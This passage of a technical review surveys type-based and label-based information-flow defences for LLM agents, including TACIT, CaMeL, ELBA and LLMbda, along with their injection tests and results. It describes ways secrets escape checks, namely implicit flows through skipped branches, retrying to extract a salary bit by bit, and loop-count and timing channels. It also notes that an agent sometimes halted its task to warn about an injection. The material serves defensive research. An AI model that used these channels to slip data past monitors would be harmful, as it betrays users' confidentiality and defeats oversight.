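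The `requestFileSystem` block can return a wrapped value, as the first snippet does, but file access ends at the closing bracket. The agent might try to keep that access by returning a function that writes to `notes` later. That function's type would mention a capability that doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects it as well.

A related method, `flatMap`, combines several wrapped values. The agent could use it to build the list of underpaid employees, which would stay wrapped like the salaries it came from.

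### What the agent and the user see

The accepted snippet ends by printing `underpaid`. TACIT sends printed text back to the agent, where it enters the model's context, and to the user through a separate secure channel. Both receive the same text for ordinary values, but for a wrapped value like `underpaid`, the agent receives `Classified(****)` while the user sees the real answer, `true` or `false`.

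The wrapper lasts for the whole session, so if the payroll officer asks a follow-up question, the agent can compute on `underpaid` again, still without learning the answer. Its access to the payroll folder has ended by then, and it would have to request access again to read another payslip.

Error messages can quote the hidden text, as they can in CaMeL. *Safe Mode*, in Scala's official documentation, explains that errors are too common to track in types. TACIT therefore contains them while the program runs, using Scala's standard `Try` feature to turn an error into an ordinary value that can stay inside a wrapper.

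This makes mistakes harder to notice. When Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on AgentDojo, if an error occurred inside `map`, the agent saw no sign of failure and the user got an empty answer. They told the models to return a message such as "No matching transaction" instead of raising an error.

### A local model for reading text

A line of code can compare a salary with a number, but explaining a payslip in plain words requires a language model. TACIT's library has a `chat` function that sends text to a second model, which the user trusts and can run locally. If the input is a `Classified[String]`, so is the reply. The agent can have the second model explain Ana's payslip, then save the explanation in a protected folder or show it to the user, without reading the payslip or the explanation.

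The compiler can't check how the second model works. `chat` also accepts ordinary text and returns an ordinary reply, so if the model retained earlier requests, the agent could ask about them and receive Ana's salary as plain text. The model therefore has to start fresh with every request. TACIT's settings also accept the address of a hosted model, and an administrator who entered one would be sending the salaries to the company that runs it.

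### Closing the language's escape routes

Ordinary Scala lets programmers override the type checker. A type cast makes the compiler treat a value as if it had a different type, and reflection lets a running program find and call functions by name. Either could make a function that uses the network look pure. Safe mode, a restricted version of Scala, forbids both, as well as any library code that might have effects the compiler doesn't track.

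Developers can exempt a library module by marking it `@assumeSafe`, a mark the compiler doesn't verify. Scala's example is an email module that asks the user to confirm every message. Since this module declares no capabilities, code inside `map` could presumably call it, and only the user's confirmation would then protect the payslip.

At first, TACIT relied only partly on the compiler for these restrictions. It also searched the agent's code for forbidden patterns, according to lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's code page as of March 2026. Such a search can miss an unsafe feature that nobody listed. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of the documentation from October, describes an added option to turn on the compiler's own safe mode as well.

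### The safety test

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a folder of access keys, a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 ordinary tasks, some of which needed the secrets, such as summarising a confidential incident report or removing names from employee reviews. They paired each task with ten prompt injections. The simplest were notes in code comments, and the more advanced ones included ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files.

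They added 11 hostile requests from the user. Five asked for secrets outright, and six used a pretext, such as an administrator replacing passwords in an emergency. This made 131 trials per model, which they ran with and without the `Classified` wrapper. The table shows the percentage of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model | Trials | With wrapper | Without wrapper |
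|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 hostile requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 hostile requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

The overall percentages understate how much the wrapper helped, because both models resisted nearly all the injections without it. The wrapper made a larger difference on the hostile requests. Without it, MiniMax revealed secrets in eight of the 11 cases and Claude in two. Still, the attacks were mostly attempts to persuade the model, and a determined attacker would also look for flaws in the compiler and the library.

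The agents could still do ordinary tasks with the wrapper. Claude completed 99.2% of them with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Claude's lower score without the wrapper may have come from the test's limits on time and number of steps, which it often exceeded. It also sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

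### Does writing Scala make agents worse?

Odersky and colleagues also compared agents that write Scala with agents that call tools in the usual way. They used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and ran each task ten times.

| Model | Airline, usual tools | Airline, Scala | Shop, usual tools | Shop, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
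| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

The Scala agents did slightly better in every case, perhaps because tool results came in a clearer format and the compiler's error messages helped the models fix mistakes. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved five fewer with Scala (41.7%) than with its usual tools (43.3%).

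The compiler rejected few snippets. On τ²-bench, 0.32% to 7.93% of snippets needed a retry, depending on the model and setting, and those averaged 1.06 to 1.39 retries. Checking a snippet usually took less than a second.

These figures measure the effect of writing Scala, not of hiding data. On τ²-bench, the tools returned customers' orders and reservations as ordinary values, which the agent could read. AgentDojo is more informative about hiding data because Odersky and colleagues wrapped the contents of its emails, files, chat messages and reviews. The next table shows the percentage of user tasks completed, with CaMeL's published scores for the same models.

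| Model and system | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 53.8 | 1.4 | 52.8 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 50.5 | 64.3 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 81.4 | 74.3 | 62.5 | 68.6 |
| o4-mini-high, TACIT | 52.9 | 68.6 | 59.0 | 47.6 |

Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' scores comparable, which is fair for three of the four suites with Gemini. With o4-mini-high, however, TACIT completed far fewer office and Slack tasks. Across both models combined, one injection succeeded against TACIT, when the agent quoted hotel reviews that recommended a different hotel.

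However, the AgentDojo version doesn't seem to have enforced local purity. Its tools for sending email and money require no capability, and the instructions warned models that any action inside `map` takes effect immediately. An agent could apparently pay a bill from inside `map`, using an amount it never saw. The results therefore measure how well an agent works when it can't read the data, not whether the compiler stops the data from leaving.

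### What users still have to trust

Users have to trust the compiler, TACIT's library of about 1,000 lines, the system that runs the checked code, and the local model. Researchers have produced machine-checked proofs for the type system underneath capture checking, but nobody has yet proved that safe mode provides every guarantee claimed for it. In early 2026, Scala's documentation still described capture checking as "highly experimental and unstable".

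The agent must also have no other way to reach the files. Claude Code, for example, has its own tools for reading files and running commands, which would bypass the wrapper, so lampepfl recommends switching them off. The administrator must also list every folder that contains secrets, because a secret in an unlisted folder isn't wrapped.

Odersky and colleagues exclude several problems from the guarantee. Code inside `map` could reveal something about a salary through how long it runs or whether it finishes. The guarantee also doesn't cover external commands, because they run outside Scala. If the agent has permission to run `cat`, which prints a file, it could receive Ana's payslip as plain text. TACIT can restrict which commands the agent may run, but its types can't control what a permitted command does. Finally, the compiler doesn't check whether an answer is right. If an agent compared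 monthly salaries with a yearly minimum, the resulting list would be useless, even though it would stay confidential.

### Letting the local model write code

TACIT's agent has to write the function for `map` before anything opens the payslip, so a function written for monthly salaries might misread a payslip that lists an hourly wage. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from several of the same researchers, addresses this limit by adding an instruction, `agent[T](task)`, that a program can use wherever it needs a value of type T. When the running program reaches this instruction, a model writes code to produce the value, and the compiler checks that code as if a programmer had written it there.

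Inside `map`, the program can give this job to the trusted local model:

```scala
val underpaid = slip.map { text =>
  local.agent[Boolean]("Is this pay below 2,000 a month?")
}
```

The hosted model writes these lines without access to `text`. When the lines run, the local model reads the payslip and writes code that suits the payslip's format. The compiler requires this new code to be pure and to return true or false. Zhao and colleagues do not report a separate test of this arrangement.

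They do report how often the compiler rejects the code that models write. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, it rejected 8.6% of the code from DeepSeek V4 Flash, and about two-thirds of the questions needed no retry. The same model had more trouble with conversations, and the compiler rejected 22.4% of its code on τ²-bench's shop tasks. On tasks for a telephone company, the compiler rejected 89% of the code from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model.

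With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA completed 76.0% of 392 tasks on τ²-bench and an ordinary agent completed 90.0%, although the paper's abstract describes the two as "on par". TACIT's small gains on the same benchmark may therefore not carry over to other ways of writing typed code.

On AgentDojo, LACUNA's completion rates were within seven percentage points of TACIT's in every suite. Seven of 949 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini-high. Zhao and colleagues point out that types limit which tools an agent can use but don't stop an attacker from misusing a tool the task needs. For example, an agent that must send email can still send the wrong one.

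### Types for the whole application

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, apply a similar idea in Haskell, a language where functions are pure unless their types show otherwise. In their system, ELBA, a developer defines a type for the actions a task allows. The payroll office could define `PayrollAction`, with operations for fetching a payslip and emailing it to an employee. If the developer asks the agent for a program of this type, the compiler rejects any program that does anything else, such as deleting a file.

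Types can also control where data come from. In one example, an agent compiling a bibliography can write only entries of type `Trusted Bib`, which it must fetch from a database of computer science papers. On 100 such tasks, ELBA made no errors in 925 citations, while an ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002.

The same rules apply to code that people write around the agent and to any sub-agents it starts. A parent agent can give a sub-agent stricter limits but not looser ones. Zhou and colleagues prove that adding agents doesn't weaken what the language already guarantees. Let traces(e) be all the sequences of outside actions that a program e can produce, and let P be a rule about them. The theorem is:

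if P(traces(e)) holds for every ordinary program e of type t, it also holds for every program of type t that contains agent calls.

The proof replaces each agent call with ordinary code that requests a program from the model, checks its type and runs it only if it passes. The result is an ordinary program of the same type, so the language's original guarantee applies. The theorem therefore covers only rules that the language already enforces.

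Ordinary Haskell types don't record who may read Ana's payslip, so ELBA uses LIO, an existing library that tracks this with labels while the program runs. Whenever the program reads data, LIO updates a current label that covers everything read so far. The agent can also have a sub-agent read a payslip in isolation and return a labelled explanation. The agent can pass this explanation to an email tool without reading it, and the tool can check the label against the recipient. Haskell's types stop the agent's code from bypassing LIO.

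Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four recent models. With policies on, ELBA completed eight to ten tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed four to six. ELBA took about three times as long because it queried the model again after reading data.

Because no injection succeeded against either system, even with policies off, the researchers changed ELBA so that any sub-agent that read an injection received it as its own instructions. Over 735 trials per model, 16–42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. The policies also blocked legitimate work, reducing the share of completed tasks from 67–76% to 40–48%.

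These tests measure resistance to injected instructions, not secrecy. ELBA's sub-agents read the Slack messages in their prompts, so the companies that host the models received those messages.

### What types catch early and what they miss

A type checker examines the whole snippet before any of it runs, whereas CaMeL blocks a forbidden call only when the program reaches it. Zhao and colleagues show this with a snippet that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns the wrong type of result. The compiler rejects the snippet, so the balance stays at 100. The agent can also read the compiler's error message without the censoring that CaMeL needs, because the message describes only the code.

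Types also stop implicit flows that CaMeL's normal mode misses, such as the message to the labour inspector. In TACIT, the agent might write it like this:

```scala
slip.map { text =>
  if text.toInt < 2000 then
    httpPost("https://inspector.example/contact",
             "Please call the payroll office.")
}
```

The compiler rejects the code because `httpPost` needs a network capability. Moving the `if` outside `map` doesn't work either, because the result of the comparison is still in a wrapper. Odersky and colleagues describe this as noninterference, leaving aside timing and termination.

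That strictness also blocks useful work. An agent that should file a correction request whenever an employee is underpaid can't do so from inside `map`, just as it can't contact the inspector. A developer could add a trusted tool that accepts a hidden yes or no and files the request, but this tool would release information by design, and the developer would have to decide whether that was acceptable. CaMeL can do the same task with an ordinary `if` statement because its normal mode allows the leak.

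TACIT's agent can read a result that isn't secret before choosing its next step, while CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program in advance. It can also define its own functions, which CaMeL's restricted Python doesn't allow. Each function's type lists the capabilities it uses, so the compiler can check functions one at a time instead of tracing data through the entire program. TACIT also doesn't have to update a label at every step while the code runs.

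TACIT doesn't distinguish one employee's secrets from another's. Ana's and Ben's payslips both have the type `Classified[String]`, so if a developer added an email tool that accepted this type, the compiler would let the agent send Ben's payslip to Ana. CaMeL catches this mistake because each value carries a list of the people allowed to read it.

A developer could give every employee's data a different type, but the agent often doesn't know whose data a file contains until it opens the file. The email tool would therefore have to check at run time whether the recipient is allowed to read the payslip, as LIO does. TACIT already makes some decisions at run time. Its compiler makes sure that code asks for access to a folder or website, and its library then checks whether the particular file or address is allowed.

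According to Glama, later versions of TACIT can send wrapped text to approved websites, and the reply comes back wrapped too. The agent could then send payslips to an outside payroll service without reading them. The library checks only that the website is on the approved list, so the service would have to make sure each payslip reaches the right employee.

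## What can leak even when every label check passes?

TACIT's compiler rejects code in which whether a message is sent depends on a salary. Such leaks are harder to catch for systems that track labels while a program runs, because they check only the steps the program takes. The steps it skips, whether it fails and how long it runs can also reveal a secret, but these signals carry no label.

### The branch the program didn't take

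Suppose the payroll agent's program starts with a default answer and changes it if necessary:

```
status = "paid enough"
if ana_slip.salary < 2000:
    status = "underpaid"
send_email(to="Inspector", body=status)
```

In strict mode, CaMeL applies the condition's label to everything computed inside the `if` block. If Ana earns 1,800, `status` gets the label {Ana, Payroll}, and the policy blocks the email. If Ana earns 2,840, the program skips the assignment, `status` keeps its initial public label, and the inspector receives "paid enough". An inspector who gets this message about some employees and nothing about the others can work out who is underpaid. *Information Flow Control in WebKit's JavaScript Bytecode* (2014), a study of label tracking in a web browser, uses a minimal program of the same form.

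With a second variable, the program can give the inspector the answer without triggering any block. The computer scientist J. S. Fenton described this trick in 1974, and Denning later rewrote it as ordinary program code. A payroll version looks like this:

```
salary_ok = True
underpaid = True
if ana_slip.salary < 2000:
    salary_ok = False
if salary_ok:
    underpaid = False
if underpaid:
    send_email(to="Inspector", body="Please call the payroll office.")
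```

The table follows both runs. "Secret" stands for the label {Ana, Payroll}.

| Step | Ana earns 1,800 | Ana earns 2,840 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both variables are True and public | Both variables are True and public |
| `if` the salary is below 2,000 | `salary_ok` becomes False, secret | Skipped: `salary_ok` stays True, public |
| `if salary_ok` | Skipped: `underpaid` stays True, public | `underpaid` becomes False, public |
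| `if underpaid` | The email goes out | No email |

In both runs, `underpaid` ends up with the right answer and a public label, so every check passes. Garby and colleagues found this gap in CaMeL's interpreter. They also found that inserting untrusted text into a longer string made the text count as trusted, which could weaken a policy that accepts only trusted recipients.

The second kind of leak takes deliberate effort, but a model that isn't trying to leak anything routinely writes code like the first program.

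*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) calls a flow through a skipped assignment "hidden". A type checker can catch hidden flows because it examines both branches before the program runs. A run-time monitor needs a cruder rule, no-sensitive-upgrade, which forbids changing a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. Under this rule, the second program never emails the inspector. It stops at `salary_ok = False` if Ana earns 1,800, and skips that line and finishes normally if she earns 2,840.

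The rule also stops harmless programs, because the monitor can't determine whether the variable would have reached an outsider. A less strict version allows the assignment but marks the variable as "partially leaked", and stops the program only if a later decision depends on it. This version originally handled only two labels, public and secret. *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues, 2015) extends it to richer sets of labels, which can include lists of permitted readers.

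### Repeating a one-bit leak

Under either rule, the program may stop early for one salary and finish for another. Anyone who can see whether it finished learns one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Most tracking systems allow a leak of this size.

The leak can grow in CaMeL because the retry loop keeps no record of what caused a failure. Garby and colleagues point out that whoever controls this loop could repeat the test with a different threshold each time and recover the whole salary, one bit per run. Censoring the error messages doesn't help, because the failure itself reveals the result of the test. An honest planner has no reason to write such tests, so this leak matters most when the model or its provider is hostile.

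Peters-Gill and colleagues, who extended CaMeL to groups of agents, respond to both criticisms. Their system, multi-CaMeL, uses the same interpreter, so it misses the same skipped assignments, a flaw they call important to fix. It never retries a failed program, so it doesn't have the retry leak, but a simple coding mistake by the planner can end the task.

They also permit "branch steering", in which data determine which of the planned branches runs. They guarantee only that untrusted data can't add a branch the planner didn't write. A program that contacts the inspector only about underpaid employees satisfies this guarantee but violates noninterference. Peters-Gill and colleagues add that the classical approach of listing the hidden channels and narrowing each one may not be enough for agents that behave more strategically.

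### What sixteen answers reveal

Suppose an outsider knows only that Ana's salary is one of 65,536 whole-dollar amounts, from 0 to 65,535. A well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the possibilities. If Ana earns 2,840, asking whether the salary is below 32,768, 16,384, 8,192, 4,096 and 2,048 leaves the 2,048 amounts from 2,048 to 4,095. Eleven more halvings leave one amount, so sixteen answers are enough:

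2¹⁶ = 65,536.

More generally, singling out one of N possibilities takes log₂ N yes-or-no answers, rounded up. If all the amounts are equally likely at the start, an outsider who has received k answers can guess the salary with a probability of at most

2ᵏ / N.

After four answers, the chance is still only 1 in 4,096. But outsiders usually know something already. If they know that Ana earns between 1,500 and 3,000, eleven answers are enough. Answers with more options also use up the protection faster, since choosing one of eight pay bands reveals as much as three yes-or-no answers.

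FIDES does not count this total when it applies its exception for yes-or-no answers, because the label is the same after one answer as after sixteen. Garby and colleagues make the related complaint that nobody inspecting a run can tell whether an answer allowed under the exception was harmless or part of a leak. The exception therefore suits questions that the payroll office fixes in advance, since repeating them reveals nothing new as long as the salary stays the same, but not questions whose thresholds the agent chooses.

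### What a budget on releases would have to count

One remedy is to give each secret a budget and count every release against it, across all questions, tasks and agents. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *Answer-Only Disclosure* that if each answer about a document has a budget of β, the guarantee for n answers is only nβ, so they recommend keeping one ledger per document. Per-document ledgers could still undercount releases of Ana's salary if it appears both on her payslip and in a record of bank transfers.

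The budget also has to include refusals, errors and visible actions, since each can reveal the answer to a question about the salary. It has to cover all the exits together. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a possible attack that splits one protected fact across several messages, each of which passes a content check on its own.

Yuan and colleagues found a channel that a budget on answers alone would not cover. They studied assistants in which a small model on the user's device reads a private document and works with a larger model in the cloud. In one common arrangement, the small model drafts a few words at a time, and the large model accepts or rejects them. The researchers hid a six-digit code in test documents and asked the assistant for it. The code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions the complete code reached the cloud in rejected drafts.

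The paper's own system, ADLER, sends the cloud only the approved question and pieces of the answer the user sees. Its ledger records how much the private document changed each piece of text from what the system would have written without it, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A six-digit code contains 13.8 nats, and a salary with 65,536 equally likely values contains 11.1.

A leakage limit low enough to protect such a secret allows little useful work. On maths problems whose numbers were hidden from the cloud, ADLER with the smaller of two local models solved 76.9% with no limit and 1.2% with a limit of 16 nats per answer. The same limit made little difference on questions about documents, but it gives no guarantee for a salary that contains only 11.1 nats of information. At 4 nats, the upper bound on an attacker's chance of guessing the six-digit code is still 34%, and the same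 formula gives about 42% for the salary. The bound is this high because the limit applies to average leakage, so a system could usually reveal nothing and sometimes reveal everything. Keeping the risk for the code to one in a thousand would require a limit of 0.006 nats.

*MNC* (2026) reports a less severe trade-off for messages between agents. As the cumulative budget rose to 1.0 on the paper's scale, the share of tasks completed rose from 42.1% to 56.7%, and leakage to the strongest attacker tested rose from 1.2% to 4.8%. Doubling the budget to 2.0 increased leakage to 6.2%, but the agents completed no more tasks.

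Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, a paper on an agent system from Amazon, outline a budget based on what an agent has read. They haven't built it yet. For each kind of data, such as payroll records, the system would keep two running totals, and the leak could be no larger than the smaller one:

leak ≤ min(total read, total sent after reading).

The meter counts every byte of an outgoing message as a possible leak, because the model could have encoded a secret in any of them. But an agent can't reveal more about the sensitive data than it has read, however much it writes afterward. If it reads 64 bytes of payroll data and then sends two 50-byte requests, it can have leaked at most 64 bytes, even though it sent 100.

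This makes the bound safe but coarse. If the payroll agent reads a 2,000-byte payslip and sends a 100-byte email, the bound is 100 bytes, or 800 bits, which is fifty times what is needed to reveal the salary. For tighter control, Eisenach and colleagues propose splitting the work between two agents. The first reads the payroll and has no network access. The second has network access but no secrets, and it offers the first a menu of N options. The first agent picks one, so each choice reveals at most log₂ N bits, however much that agent has read. With eight options, the limit is three bits per choice.

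### Loop counts, errors and timing

Some signals never appear in a tool's arguments, so a label check can't catch them. Tallam and Miller describe a program that fetches the same harmless page once for every unit of a secret number. Anyone who can read the website's log can then count the fetches to learn the number. Similarly, anyone who can count the payroll agent's separate correction requests can learn how many employees are underpaid.

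Tallam and Miller suggest capping the number of repeated requests or combining them into one. A cap of 100 still reveals any number below 100, and it blocks legitimate larger jobs. Combining the requests works better, but it needs a tool that accepts a whole list, and the size of the request can still reveal the list's length.

An error that occurs only for certain salaries leaks one bit about the salary. The proposed remedy is for tools to return either a result or an error as an ordinary value, and for the program to follow the same steps in both cases. The developer has to rewrite the tools, and the agent does unnecessary work after a failure. Hidden failures are also harder for the user to notice, as happened with the empty answers in TACIT's tests.

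Timing is the hardest of these channels to close. A model might take longer to explain an underpaid employee's payslip because it adds a paragraph about the minimum wage, and the email's arrival time would show the difference. Tallam and Miller list several countermeasures:

- taking precise clocks away from untrusted code, or making them less exact with random variation
- running tool calls in a fixed order and at fixed times
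- making every sensitive step last as long as the slowest possible case.

Removing a program's clock doesn't prevent timing leaks to an outsider who has a clock. Random delays are also a weak defense. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) cites earlier research in which information still leaked despite random and adaptive delays, and only sending at a constant rate stopped a determined observer.

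Constant timing adds long waits when a model does the work. At the speeds Tallam and Miller quote for GPT-4, one request takes a second or two, and checking ten emails can take more than ten seconds. If the agent must hide how many emails there were, a user with one email waits as long as a user with ten. Tallam and Miller propose these measures but don't test them on CaMeL, so their effect and full overhead are unknown. The guarantees of TACIT and ADLER do not cover timing.

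### Putting labels on conversations

Garby and colleagues address the gaps in CaMeL with LLMbda, a minimal programming language (a "calculus") for agents. It is small enough that the researchers can prove how information moves through every program written in it.

In LLMbda, every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The conversation's label is the join of the labels on everything the program has sent, and each reply inherits it. If the reply is code, the code runs under that label, so nothing it computes can have a less restrictive label.

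A program can keep a payslip out of the main conversation like this:

```
let note = fork (
  let _ = clear in
  @("Explain this payslip in plain words: " + ana_slip))
```

The symbol `@` sends a prompt and returns the reply. `fork` copies the conversation and discards the copy afterward, and `clear` empties the copy before the program sends the payslip. The explanation carries the label {Ana, Payroll}, while the main conversation stays public. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture, but in LLMbda a programmer can write it in a few lines and change it for a different task.

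Fenton's trick doesn't work with LLMbda's variables, because a variable never changes once it has a value. An `if` returns a new value, which carries the condition's label whichever branch ran. A conversation does change, however, so the model's memory could take the variable's place:

```
let _ = @"Remember: Ana is paid enough." in
let _ = if underpaid then @"Correction: Ana is underpaid." else () in
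@"Is Ana paid enough?"
```

If Ana is underpaid, the interpreter stops at the correction, because a secret would otherwise determine whether a public conversation receives a message. This applies the no-sensitive-upgrade rule to a conversation. If Ana is paid enough, the program finishes. Anyone who can see whether the program finishes can therefore still learn one bit, whether Ana is underpaid.

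Exceptions need an explicit instruction, which makes them easy to find in a program. The instruction `endorse` marks untrusted data as trusted. An agent might need `endorse` when a user asks it to pay a bill and the account number comes from the bill. `endorse` can't change who may read the data, and it has no effect in code that the model wrote after reading untrusted text, because the result keeps that text's label. The same mathematics would allow a similar instruction for declassification, which the payroll office would need to send the list of underpaid employees to an inspector, but the published language doesn't include one.

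### What the theorem guarantees

LLMbda's main theorem is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. If two payrolls differ only in Ana's salary, and an outsider isn't allowed to read that salary, the theorem implies that any difference in the results the outsider sees must come from runs that don't finish.

To state this exactly, let μ(x) be the probability that the outsider sees result x with the first payroll, and ν(x) the probability with the second. The probabilities add up to less than 1 if some runs go on forever or the interpreter stops them. The theorem guarantees that some set of probabilities ω covers both:

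μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every x, with all the ω(x) adding up to at most 1.

Suppose an agent sends the inspector either message A or message B. If Ana is paid enough, it sends A in 60% of runs and B in 40%. If she is underpaid, it sends A in 60% and B in 30%, and the other 10% stop early. The theorem allows this because the higher percentages for each message, 60% for A and 40% for B, add up to 100%. It rules out an agent that instead sends A in 90% of runs and B in 10% when Ana is underpaid, because the higher percentages would then be 90% for A and 40% for B, which add up to more than 100%.

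The proof uses an imaginary interpreter that skips any step as soon as it depends on a secret and puts an empty value in its place. This interpreter gives the same results for both payrolls because it never uses the salary. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the real interpreter does, so its probabilities can serve as ω.

### What the theorem concedes

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the guarantee compares how likely each result is, not what happens in one run. It also assumes that the probability of each reply depends only on the conversation so far. This assumption would fail if a hosting company remembered Ana's payslip from a discarded conversation and used it to answer a later prompt.

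The theorem also doesn't count the company that hosts the model as an outsider. `fork` doesn't keep the payslip from that company, so a payroll office that distrusts the company still needs a local model.

A "termination-insensitive" standard allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes. *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (Hunt, Sands and Stucki, 2022) gives the example of a program that finishes only if a secret number is zero or less. Termination-insensitive standards permit this leak because they also permit useful loops that depend on secrets. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) describes a stricter standard, progress-sensitive noninterference, which forbids the leak.

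Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on the difference that unfinished runs can make to the visible results:

½ × the sum of |μ(x) − ν(x)| ≤ the average probability of not finishing.

In the example where 10% of runs stop early, both sides equal 5%. If every run finishes, each result must be exactly as likely with one payroll as with the other.

If an agent acts while it runs, the point where it stops can reveal more than one bit. Suppose it emails employees in a known order and stops at the first one who is underpaid. The last email then shows where in the list that person is. LLMbda's model doesn't cover this case because it represents tools and data sources as part of the program instead of as outside systems that respond immediately. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation.

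### What Lean has checked

Garby and colleagues wrote their definitions, proofs and interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They proved noninterference, and also that `endorse` can't weaken the protection of secrets, whatever untrusted data an attacker chooses. They also proved that the interpreter produces results with the probabilities given in the definitions, so the theorems apply to the same interpreter that calls the model during a task. CaMeL has no comparable proof, so finding its gaps took a careful reading of its Python code.

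The proofs do not cover some parts of the system, including the code that contacts the model over the network and the software that connects LLMbda to AgentDojo. Developers also have to label each data source correctly and put checks in the right tools. If the payroll database returned Ana's salary with a public label, the interpreter would let it go anywhere.

### Results on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues tested the language with Randori, their agent that practises on artificial data before its one real run. During practice, every file contains placeholder text, and tools that would change something do nothing. The model can read practice errors in full because they can't reveal real secrets. This design closes CaMeL's retry channel within a task, though a user who started the same task sixteen times could still collect sixteen bits.

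The table shows Randori's results on AgentDojo's banking tasks alongside the CaMeL scores from the same study. Each figure is the number of successes in 48 attempts without attacks.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Randori without `endorse` | Not tested | 30 | 26 |
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 | Not tested | 34 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 | Not tested | 18 |

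Randori always enforces its labels, yet it did about as well as CaMeL with policy checks off, given the uncertainty in such a small test. Turning the checks on cut CaMeL's completed tasks by almost half. Better label tracking doesn't explain all of Randori's advantage over CaMeL with checks on, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and less strictly, and its planner can use `endorse` to let untrusted data through where a task seems to need it.

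The security test paired each task with nine attacks and ran each pairing three times on each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. Randori resisted the attack in all but two. About two-thirds of the pairings were easy to resist because the attack needed a tool or file that the program for the user's task would never use. In the harder third, 421 of 423 runs were safe. The attacks test whether injected text can redirect the agent, but not whether an outsider could infer a secret from the agent's choices. The evidence about these implicit flows comes from the theorem.

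Both successful attacks came from the same pairing, with GPT-5.2. The user asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planner had endorsed the payment details, so the label checks didn't block the payment. Without `endorse`, Randori blocks this attack, but it also can't pay a genuine bill from a file.

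## What happens to labels once a model has read the data?

LLMbda gives each of a model's replies the joined labels of everything in the conversation. Ordinary code allows much finer tracking. Take two lines from a payroll program:

```
pay_month = slip.month
shortfall = 2000 - slip.salary
```

Only the second line uses the salary, so a tracker can restrict `shortfall` and leave `pay_month` public. A programming language has a limited set of operations, and each can have a fixed rule for passing on labels.

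A language model's code doesn't show which inputs affected a given output. The model represents its context as long lists of numbers, combines them through many layers to choose the next token (a word or part of one), and repeats the process with that token added. Every input therefore taints the output, as Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. If an agent reads Ana's payslip and then writes "The office closes at noon on Friday", her salary probably had no effect on the sentence, but nobody can confirm that from the code. A tracker that must never miss a leak has to label the sentence as if it contained the salary. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, call the result "taint explosion".

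### Ten steps of a payroll task

Suppose the payroll agent uses the plain loop, in which every tool result enters the context. Before the agent sends a message, a check compares the context's label with the list of recipients.

| Step | Action | Who may read the context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up this month's pay date | Anyone | Done |
| 2 | Email the pay date to all staff | Anyone | Sent |
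| 3 | Read Ana's payslip | Ana, Payroll | Done |
| 4 | Email Ana an explanation | Ana, Payroll | Sent |
| 5 | Ask the caterer to confirm Friday's lunch | Ana, Payroll | Blocked |
| 6 | Read Ben's payslip | Payroll | Done |
| 7 | Email Ben an explanation | Payroll | Blocked |
| 8 | Tell all staff the office closes early | Payroll | Blocked |
| 9 | Save a note in the payroll folder | Payroll | Saved |
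| 10 | Email the pay date to a new employee | Payroll | Blocked |

If the agent does its job properly, none of the four blocked messages reveals a salary to anyone who may not see it. The email in step 10 contains the same date that was sent without being blocked in step 2. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that further reading cannot lift such a block, because each new piece of data either shortens the list of permitted readers or leaves it unchanged.

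FIDES avoids some of this by keeping payslips in variables. But when the model has to read a payslip, giving its reply a finer label requires estimating which parts of the context influenced the reply. That estimate could be wrong, and an attacker who can add text to the context might be able to change it.

### Answering again without the restricted documents

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed an early method in 2024. Suppose a user asks when salaries are paid, and the context contains the public staff handbook and Ana's payslip, both of which give the date.

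1. The model answers from both documents: "28 June".
2. The system removes the payslip and measures how likely the model now finds the same answer.
3. If the answer is still almost as likely, the model answers again from the handbook alone. The system returns only this new answer and labels it public.

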